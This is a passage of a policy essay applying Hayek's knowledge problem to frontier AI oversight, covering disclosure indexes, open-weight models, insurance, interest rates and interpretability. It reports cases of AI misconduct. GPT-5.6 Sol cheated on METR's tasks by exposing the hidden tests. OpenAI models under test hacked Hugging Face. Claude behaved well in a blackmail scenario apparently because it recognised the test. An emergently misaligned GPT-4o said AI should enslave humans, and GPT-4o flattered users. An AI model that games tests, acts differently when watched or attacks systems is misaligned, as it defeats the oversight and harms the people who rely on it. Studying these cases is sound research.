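The averages rose and then fell sharply, but the method changed each time. The abstract of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers first searched for public information, then in 2024 asked companies to submit reports. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of nearly 17 items each. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the items and set a stricter standard for adequate disclosure, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that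 published exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

Some of the decline was still real. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues report that Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost 5 and Google 6. A stricter test alone would not obviously lower some companies' scores so much more than others'. But effort also affects scores, as companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to find.

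Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often left out the methods or the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model that has already seen the questions can do well by recalling the answers, so its published score may be a poor measure of how well it handles new problems.

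The overall average makes the developers that matter most for catastrophic risk look more transparent than they are. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which are not usually counted as frontier developers, averaged 78, with IBM at 95. The group that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek averaged 36, and xAI scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But a company at the frontier may have more to lose, because its closest rivals could make better use of what it published.

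The Index is only a rough guide to knowledge about catastrophes. It gives the water used in training the same weight as a company's defences against theft of the model. It covers only public disclosure, so it misses anything a company tells a government in confidence. A missing point does not prove that a company is hiding an answer, because the company may never have measured, for example, the overlap between its training data and its tests.

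A study that California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, reached a similar conclusion. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, with information lacking on data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. This is not fully independent confirmation of the Index, because Rishi Bommasani and several of his co-authors worked on both. The California list is more useful for judging catastrophic risk, however, since safety practices and testing before release bear directly on it.

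### How long the advantage lasts

A developer's lead in capabilities is short. Other companies soon release open-weight models of similar ability, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test roughly what the developer's model could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open-weight models about three months behind the best models in the period to October 2025 and about four months behind since January 2026. For cyber tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months.

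Another measure also suggests that the gap has widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The report draws on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players, on which the best Anthropic model had 1,503 points and the best from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had 1,424. Under the standard chess formula, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of

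1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes. With d at 79, that is about 61%. Voters would still prefer DeepSeek's answer about four times in ten, so the difference in everyday use is modest. A small gap in popularity does not rule out a larger one in a specialised skill such as breaking into networks, which few voters test.

This kind of lag is normally measured from one release to another, so it leaves out the time the first model spent inside the company. Suppose a developer tests a model for three months before releasing it, and a comparable open-weight model appears four months after that. Outsiders who rely on downloadable models then learn what such a system can do seven months after the developer did. By then the developer probably has a better model in testing. Outsiders eventually learn what each model can do, but the developer stays ahead as long as it keeps producing better ones.

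A model can also be dangerous in the months before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary mentions in her account of the debate over slowing AI down. Even when nothing goes wrong, a government that wants a say in whether a company releases a model has to decide before the open-weight lag begins, while the developer still knows more about the model than outsiders do.

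A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot learn by studying an equally capable one. If an open-weight model becomes as good at finding software flaws as a closed model already on sale, researchers can measure that skill on the open-weight model and infer that the closed one has it too. They still cannot tell how often the closed model's safeguards fail, because those safeguards depend on its own training and on filters and monitors that run on the developer's computers. They also do not learn the developer's earlier test results or which customers tried to misuse the model.

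Open-weight developers don't necessarily publish such information either. Stanford CRFM reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 on the latest Index, despite releasing their weights. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, likewise describes disclosure about how companies develop AI as minimal for both closed and open-weight models. Anyone can experiment on a downloaded model, but the weights don't include a record of what its developers tried, what went wrong, or which results worried them.

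The spread of open-weight models can reduce what anyone knows about misuse. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer gets no log of its use. If the spies of 2025 had worked this way, each of the thirty or so targets could still have found signs of a break-in, but no company would have had a record of the whole campaign. The targets would have had to piece it together themselves, which would have required them to notice the intrusions and admit them to one another.

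## What people outside the developers know, and whether prices collect it

Each target of the 2025 espionage campaign knew things about its network that Anthropic could not have found in its own logs. Hayek's argument is strongest for this kind of knowledge. It affects how much damage an AI system could do, and the people who have it have never worked for a developer.

### What people on the spot know

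Whether an attacker with a capable model succeeds could depend on facts known to people who may know nothing about AI. A hospital technician might know that the scanners run on an old operating system because the manufacturer has not approved a newer one, that they share a network with the pharmacy, and that nobody has tested the backups since spring. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software might know of a flaw that she cannot fix without breaking thousands of older devices. At a company that makes DNA to order, the employee who screens orders for dangerous sequences might know that regular customers get a lighter check when the office is busy.

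An authority would struggle to collect such facts. Many people hold them, and although most could put what they know into words, it changes with every software update and every new colleague. They also have reasons to keep quiet, because a hospital that admits to weak security invites lawsuits and attacks. If a ministry did compile a complete list of weaknesses, attackers would want to steal it, a risk that Hayek's planner did not face in asking where the spare lorries were.

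This is a strong objection to an authority that tries to repair the weaknesses itself, but a weaker one to an authority that has to decide when a model may go on sale. Suppose inspectors visit fifty hospitals chosen at random and find that forty could not withstand an attack the model can carry out. They can conclude that releasing the model now would be dangerous without visiting the rest. But to repair the hospitals, the authority would need to know the particulars of each one, which the people who work there know.

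Users of AI products also know things that developers don't. The Daily Economy argues that companies learn more about their products' faults from billions of queries and millions of corrections than any federal oversight board could. On this view, the market already does the regulator's job, because a company whose product misleads or harms someone has to fix it or lose customers.

### A scientific discovery from outside the labs

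Some of what outsiders know is scientific knowledge they could have found wherever they worked. In 2025, researchers outside the large developers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, discovered it by accident.

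The group was using fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised dataset, to study how much models can report about themselves. Models fine-tuned on examples of risky choices described their own decisions as bold. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The main model was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

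The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it to rate its alignment, meaning how well its goals match human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100. They then asked it harmless questions, and it replied that AI should enslave humans and suggested antifreeze muffins to someone who had had enough of her husband. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone therefore does not seem to be the cause.

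Within months, OpenAI researchers followed up on the finding, crediting it to Betley's group. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and found that training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused it. They could also look inside GPT-4o, which outside researchers could not do. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, compared about 2.1 million of these before and after fine-tuning, and identified ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most effective one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

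Outsiders can do similar work on open-weight models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn examined four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in models that had behaved well before. They then searched a million web documents from a public training corpus for the origin of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nobody outside OpenAI could trace GPT-4o's behaviour back to its training data in this way.

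Later tests suggest the effect is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open-weight models showed it in both training runs. They also note that Betley's group picked the questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave about 6%. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

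Whether model size matters is still unclear. Both of Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases were very large models, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the training answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again, which is a reason for caution about other repairs that need little training, including OpenAI's.

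Emergent misalignment doesn't fit Hayek's description of local knowledge. Anyone with suitable access to a model can repeat the experiment, the result won't be out of date in a week, and its discoverers gained by publishing it. Government experts could learn about it from the papers. But no large developer published it first, which weakens the claim that only a few companies have the relevant science. Independent groups also did much of the work to find where the original result failed to hold.

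### What ChatGPT's users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks. It had done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

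Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like Fuchs identifying Gold, they could report a judgement but not explain it. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results of the user trial despite their unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised that such judgements could block a launch in future.

Users found the problem quickly. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one of them pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. By 30 April, Willison had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the fault. No team of testers could imitate all of ChatGPT's users. In its first post on the episode, which Longterm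 Wiki reproduces, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used it each week, in every culture and context.

The Daily Economy could reasonably claim this as a success, since OpenAI withdrew a faulty product within five days and no regulator had to intervene. But the conditions were favourable, because the fault showed up in ordinary conversation, people who noticed it wanted to complain, and OpenAI could undo the change in a day. Someone who gets useful help with a pathogen from a model does not want to report it, and would still have the instructions after the old version was restored.

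User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up works somewhat like a price, because it reduces a person's opinion of an answer to a single mark and leaves out the reasons. People gave flattery a thumbs-up because they enjoyed it, and OpenAI could not learn from those marks that it was bad for them, as it could from written complaints.

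### Whether wider access would reveal more

If outsiders find faults that developers miss, giving more of them better access should uncover more faults. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, used this idea to argue against licensing frontier models. He argued that no one can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would therefore have to limit people to a restricted service instead of the model itself. The few companies with full access would then know far more than everyone else, including the governments trying to control them.

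Howard proposes supporting open models instead, so that specialists in computer security, biological weapons and manipulation can all study them. He points out that computer security experts regard secrecy as a poor defence. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they build frontier models partly because nobody can understand the risks without access to the best systems, and Howard argues that the same reasoning applies to independent researchers.

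Research on emergent misalignment supports a more modest version of this. The Bonn group needed downloadable models and public training data. Betley's group needed less, since OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o while keeping the weights to itself. Schreiber and Goldstein had looked for the point in training at which the open models went wrong, but they could not do the same for GPT-4o because they could not examine it at intermediate stages. They tried slower training instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Still, outsiders discovered emergent misalignment without full access to the model. Howard's choice between an open model and a "narrow" service leaves out this possibility.

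One objection is that wider access also helps attackers. Sara Hooker, who leads the AI company Cohere's research lab, told Quanta Magazine that if people can keep training a model after its release, they can undo much of its alignment. Howard accepts that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one, but he argues that defenders with powerful models would outnumber attackers because most people are not malicious.

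Numbers matter less than how easily defenders can act on what they learn. When someone finds a flaw in a popular program, its maintainers can often send a fix to everyone who uses it, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. An attacker needs only one way into the network of the hospital in the earlier example, so the hospital has to close them all. Defenders may be at a greater disadvantage against pathogens, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

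Howard would put more effort into protecting the places where an attack would do harm. If criminals could make a pathogen on a benchtop DNA printer, he writes, securing all those printers would be a big job, but a smaller one than restricting all the world's computers. It would also be a job for people with local knowledge of where the printers are and who uses them. But owners would need time to secure them, and a developer could release an open model first. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do harm only in use. That claim is harder to defend after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still being tested.

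His argument is therefore strongest for faults in how models behave, where publication mainly helps the people who fix them, and weakest for dangerous skills, where publication helps attackers as well as defenders. Researchers can study many of these skills under supervision without the weights becoming public.

### What prices leave out

Hayek relied on prices, rather than publication, to pass on what people knew, and prices reflect only costs that somebody expects to pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should want the developer to wait.

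If the victims cannot sue, the developer's expected loss is zero. If the law makes it pay for all the damage, it can still lose no more than the $50 billion it has, so at a 1% chance its expected loss is $0.5 billion. Both amounts are less than the extra profit, so the developer has a financial reason to go ahead in either case. Even if its suppliers, customers and investors knew about the danger, the price of its product would reflect hardly any of it. Hayek's example of the smoking factory involves the same problem, but this case is harder because the damage exceeds the developer's assets.

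Economists have tried to work out what society would choose if someone did count these losses. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found, according to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and its users do not bear all of them. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP annually on reducing the risk, provided the spending worked. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even without counting any benefit to future generations.

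*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, although its results depend heavily on how much it assumes people dislike risk. All these figures come from models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But they describe a demand that no ordinary market can meet, because a person cannot buy a private share of a lower extinction risk, and people who pay nothing benefit as much as those who pay.

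### Interest rates

Financial markets might still reveal what investors collectively believe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching real interest rates, which are the returns on lending after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have less reason to save for that time, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases fewer people want to lend, and borrowers have to offer more. A simplified version of the standard theory is

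r ≈ ρ + γg + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, g is the growth rate of consumption, and p is the yearly probability of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the interest rate is about 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues take as their threshold for transformative AI that works as intended, would raise it to about 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be about 8%.

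Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, along with professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. When real rates were higher, growth over the following ten to twenty years tended to be faster. Share prices are harder to interpret, because fast growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

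In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US government bond yields moved around 15 model releases by five labs in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and were still lower fifteen trading days later. The fall began before the releases, and Andrews and Farboodi note that some outside experts had early access to the models. Fifteen releases is a small sample, and the result holds only if other important news did not regularly arrive at the same times.

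Even if investors were reacting to AI, it is hard to tell what they had learned. In a simple model, the fall means they expected slower growth, or saw a lower chance of "doom" or "bliss", or some mixture. Bliss means growth so extreme that nothing is scarce any more. Savings are useless after either event, so both have the same effect on bond prices. A government would need to know which one investors had in mind, since it would want to prevent doom and might want to hasten bliss.

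Interest rates could be low even if investors expect great change. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, which suggests that they prize safety. Traders who expect extinction can profit only if other traders adopt their view before it happens.

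Even if interest rates perfectly reflected AI risk, they would do little to guide people's responses in the way Hayek said the price of tin does. When tin becomes more expensive, canneries use less of it. A higher interest rate makes all borrowing more expensive, both for a lab that wants another data centre and for a hospital that wants to replace its old scanners, and neither can tell from the rate where the danger lies.

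### Insurance

Insurance premiums are more promising because they attach to particular risks, and they are probably the nearest equivalent to the price of tin in Hayek's example. An insurer that has to pay when someone breaks into a hospital's network has good reason to ask about the scanners and backups, and to charge less once the hospital has secured them. When the premium rises, the hospital's finance director looks for ways to lower it, even if she has never heard of the AI model that worried the insurer.

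Insurers have so far moved largely in the other direction. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injury and damage they cause to others. Before the forms took effect, Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reported strong interest from insurers. The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, which includes nearly everything frontier developers sell.

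The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the exclusions are optional. Other policies may also still pay for some AI losses. For example, a cyber or property policy might cover a logistics company whose AI system fails and interrupts its deliveries. But a lawyer told Insurance Journal (2026) that by July 2026 insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of the ISO forms. The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that some insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover if AI played any part in the loss. Policies used to cover many AI losses simply because they didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers are now stating explicitly whether they cover these losses, and that they exclude them more often than they cover them.

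A business that can't get cover learns that insurers are wary of AI, but not which of its systems is dangerous or how to make them safer. It might learn that from a premium that fell after each improvement. The exclusions also don't show that insurers expect a catastrophe. They apply equally to everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot that gives a customer harmful advice, and an insurer with no record of past claims may refuse to cover a risk simply because it can't estimate it.

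Better data could bring some of this cover back. Insurers could learn from a few years of claims how often AI-assisted intruders get into hospitals and how much a tested backup reduces losses. That data would help them insure losses that are fairly common and mostly independent. But if one model helps attackers into thousands of hospitals in the same week, the claims will all arrive together, and premiums from unaffected customers will not cover them. Like the developer in the earlier example, an insurer facing damage on that scale can lose no more than its own capital, so even a carefully calculated premium would leave out most of the harm.

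## What neither developers nor outsiders know

Nobody yet knows the answers to some of the most important questions about AI risk, such as how likely a catastrophe is or how a model would behave in a situation unlike any of its tests. Even an insurer with unlimited capital would therefore struggle to price an AI catastrophe. People who argue about Hayek and AI usually assume that somebody has the decisive knowledge, whether a few labs or millions of people on the spot. The missing answers would be scientific knowledge in Hayek's sense, so experts could collect them once they existed. Until then, developers can't act on them any better than governments can.

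### Building a model without understanding it

A frontier model consists mostly of parameters, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Its developers choose the training data, the mathematical structure and the objective, but not the parameters. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The parameters start out random. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely.

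A developer can therefore print out every parameter of its model without knowing what the model will do. A bridge's designer chose each beam for a reason and can calculate from the drawings what load the bridge will carry. Nobody can yet predict a large model's behavior from its parameters in this way, so developers run the model and observe what it does. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty words. Most of those are gibberish, but the rest far outnumber the tests anyone could run.

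Test results may also stop applying when the model changes. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language models, Bakman and colleagues proved that testing a fixed model from the outside cannot guarantee its behaviour after an update. A model can pass every safety test and then become severely misaligned after a single parameter update on harmless data. Developers cannot learn from the proof how often this happens in practice.

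### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model between input and output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a new tool for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, developed at Anthropic.

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, its activity at a given point in the text is a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in h affect the activity in the last layer, at that point and later in the text, and averaged the effects over a thousand sample texts. The averages form a table of numbers, or matrix, J. Another matrix, W, is part of the model and converts activity in the last layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out two rescaling steps, the lens is

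word scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that the activity tends to make the model output at some point, even if it does not output them this time.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider" partway through the processing, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so it must have been using the "spider" pattern to work out its original answer.

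A second experiment used an older safety test, in which Claude manages a company's email and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this test, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being tested, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic concluded that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Switching off the patterns might have disturbed the model in other ways too, but Anthropic had still learned less about its own model from the perfect score than it seemed.

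The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or part of a word), so "prompt injection" (text designed to hijack a model) appears as two entries. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense to the researchers. The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Well-practised skills, such as continuing a Spanish text, do not rely on these patterns, and a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might not either. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

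Anthropic invited outside specialists to respond. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the lens to be useful but limited in practice. A month later, Yan, Ding and colleagues wrote in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) that the lens's principle and meaning still lacked a detailed theoretical discussion, and they proposed one.

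The rest of the field faces similar limits. Barez and colleagues find that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and that the most detailed methods can need too much computing power for frontier models. Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for the model, which may produce the same outputs by a different route, so the real model may have a mechanism for deception even if they find none in the stand-in. Barez and colleagues also say that the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

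### Ball's comparison with spontaneous orders

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks there is a deeper reason for this ignorance. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, he compares neural networks to what Hayek called spontaneous orders, such as markets, which result from what people do but which nobody designed. They develop through a long search for whatever works, so Ball expects that much of what is inside them will never have an explanation that satisfies human reason. He borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that, even with complete information, the only way to learn what some systems will do is to carry out all their steps.

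Ball warns lawmakers not to demand perfect explanations, but he expects careful engineering to make models "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable".

The comparison fits some of the evidence. The patterns that the J-lens detects emerged during training, and nobody at Anthropic designed them. The comparison also fits Hayek's remark in his 1974 Nobel lecture that people can understand the general principles of a complex system without being able to predict its particular states. Civitas Institute applies this remark to language models. Developers know a good deal about how training works in general, but much less about what a given model will do with a given request.

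The comparison with spontaneous order fits less well in other respects. In the comments on the Hyperdimensional essay, a reader objected that Hayek's orders keep adapting, while a model mostly stops when training ends. Ball replied that a trained model is "a kind of frozen" emergent order. Intention is a bigger difficulty. Econlib describes spontaneous orders as unplanned and unintended, but a single company trains a model on data it selected, towards an objective it chose. A bred racehorse might be a closer comparison than a market, since the breeder aims at speed without knowing which genes produce it.

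A system with emergent properties can still be understood. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) explains that complexity scientists call a property emergent when a simpler theory with fewer variables can describe it. For example, an engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Someone may eventually find similarly simple laws for some of what models do, even if the details remain impossible to calculate.

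The most important difference is where the knowledge is. Hayek's planner lacks the facts because he cannot inspect the minds of millions of buyers, but a developer has the whole model in its data centre and can copy it, rerun it and change one part at a time, as the researchers did with the spider. Ball points out that every part of a network can be measured exactly. The developer's problem is that it cannot interpret those measurements.

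This weakens the comparison as a reason for leaving AI alone. Hayek wanted planners to leave decisions to the shipper because the shipper knew about the empty hold. Nobody has similar inside knowledge of a neural network, so a government that defers to the developer on how a model will behave in new conditions is relying on someone who also has to guess.

### One model, three measurements

Developers and outsiders also have trouble measuring what models can do now. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

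GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

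| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the first estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the middle estimate's interval is more than five working years, and the third estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

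How to count cheating depends partly on the question. An employer who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count it as failure. Someone worried about break-ins might reasonably treat the same attempts as evidence of skill, but the tasks were not designed to test that skill, so the 270-hour figure is a poor measure of it.

METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It is not clear that better access to OpenAI's secrets would have helped METR estimate the time horizon, because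 the problem was in the tests.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide them. METR thinks that distinguishing a safer model from one that is better at hiding its faults would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Even that access might not be enough, because tools such as the J-lens are incomplete.

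### Choosing experts who disagree

Nobody can calculate the answers, so a government has to rely on expert judgement. Hayek could set aside the problem of choosing the experts, but it is hard to avoid for frontier AI because well-informed people disagree about basic matters, including how soon the most dangerous systems might exist.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047. Someone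 who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%.

Developers expect major changes much sooner. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in May that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a system could automate AI research long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants. But a government would plan very differently for 2028 than for 2050.

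Specialists also disagree about what interpretability research can achieve. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it can measure practical progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing and that claims the approach has failed are exaggerated. An official who asked only one side whether to wait for better tools would get a misleadingly confident answer.

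Selecting only experts with no financial interest would leave out most of the people who have worked with internal-only models. Even the outside review of the J-lens relied on an employee of a competing developer for its technical part. But an employee who owns shares in a lab gains when investors expect rapid progress and may lose from strict rules, so her forecasts could be too early and her estimates of danger too low.

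Another way is to look at track records, though nobody has one for predicting AI catastrophes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to doubt the 2050 date, although someone could be wrong about benchmarks and still be right about how long AI will take to outperform professionals at their jobs.

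Evidence that others can check reduces the need for trust. Nanda's replication means a government does not have to take Anthropic's word for the core findings about the J-lens. Nobody can replicate a forecast, so the appointing body should want a panel whose members disagree about timing, and it should ask each side what it would expect to see in the next year or two if it were right.

### Facts that a company never puts together

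Even well-chosen experts from inside a company may not know facts that are spread across its teams. Gogoll borrows a term from logic, distributed knowledge, for facts that would together answer a question but that no single person has in full. Suppose one team at a lab finds that its new model is good at diagnosing why a laboratory procedure failed, and a second team is about to let users send the model live video. Together, these facts mean that the model could soon guide a novice through an experiment step by step, but the first team may see only a good test result and the second only a popular feature.

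Gogoll describes two obstacles that would remain even if the facts circulated freely. First, engineers classify decisions in technical terms, so they may know a fact without recognising that it matters for safety or ethics. Experience does not necessarily help, because senior engineers have spent years perfecting those same categories. Second, when an engineer does raise a concern, colleagues may trust her on how the system works but discount her view of what it could do to people. OpenAI failed in a similar way when it overruled the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, although judging the model's behaviour was those testers' job.

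An instruction to report anything dangerous would not solve this, because an employee may not recognize that what she knows is dangerous without information that someone else holds. Gogoll's argument is conceptual and concerns ordinary software companies, so it cannot show how often this happens at frontier labs. But it does identify a weakness in the claim that knowledge is concentrated in a few firms. A law requiring companies to disclose known risks would miss a risk that nobody at the company had pieced together, even if every employee were honest.

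### Learning by trial or waiting

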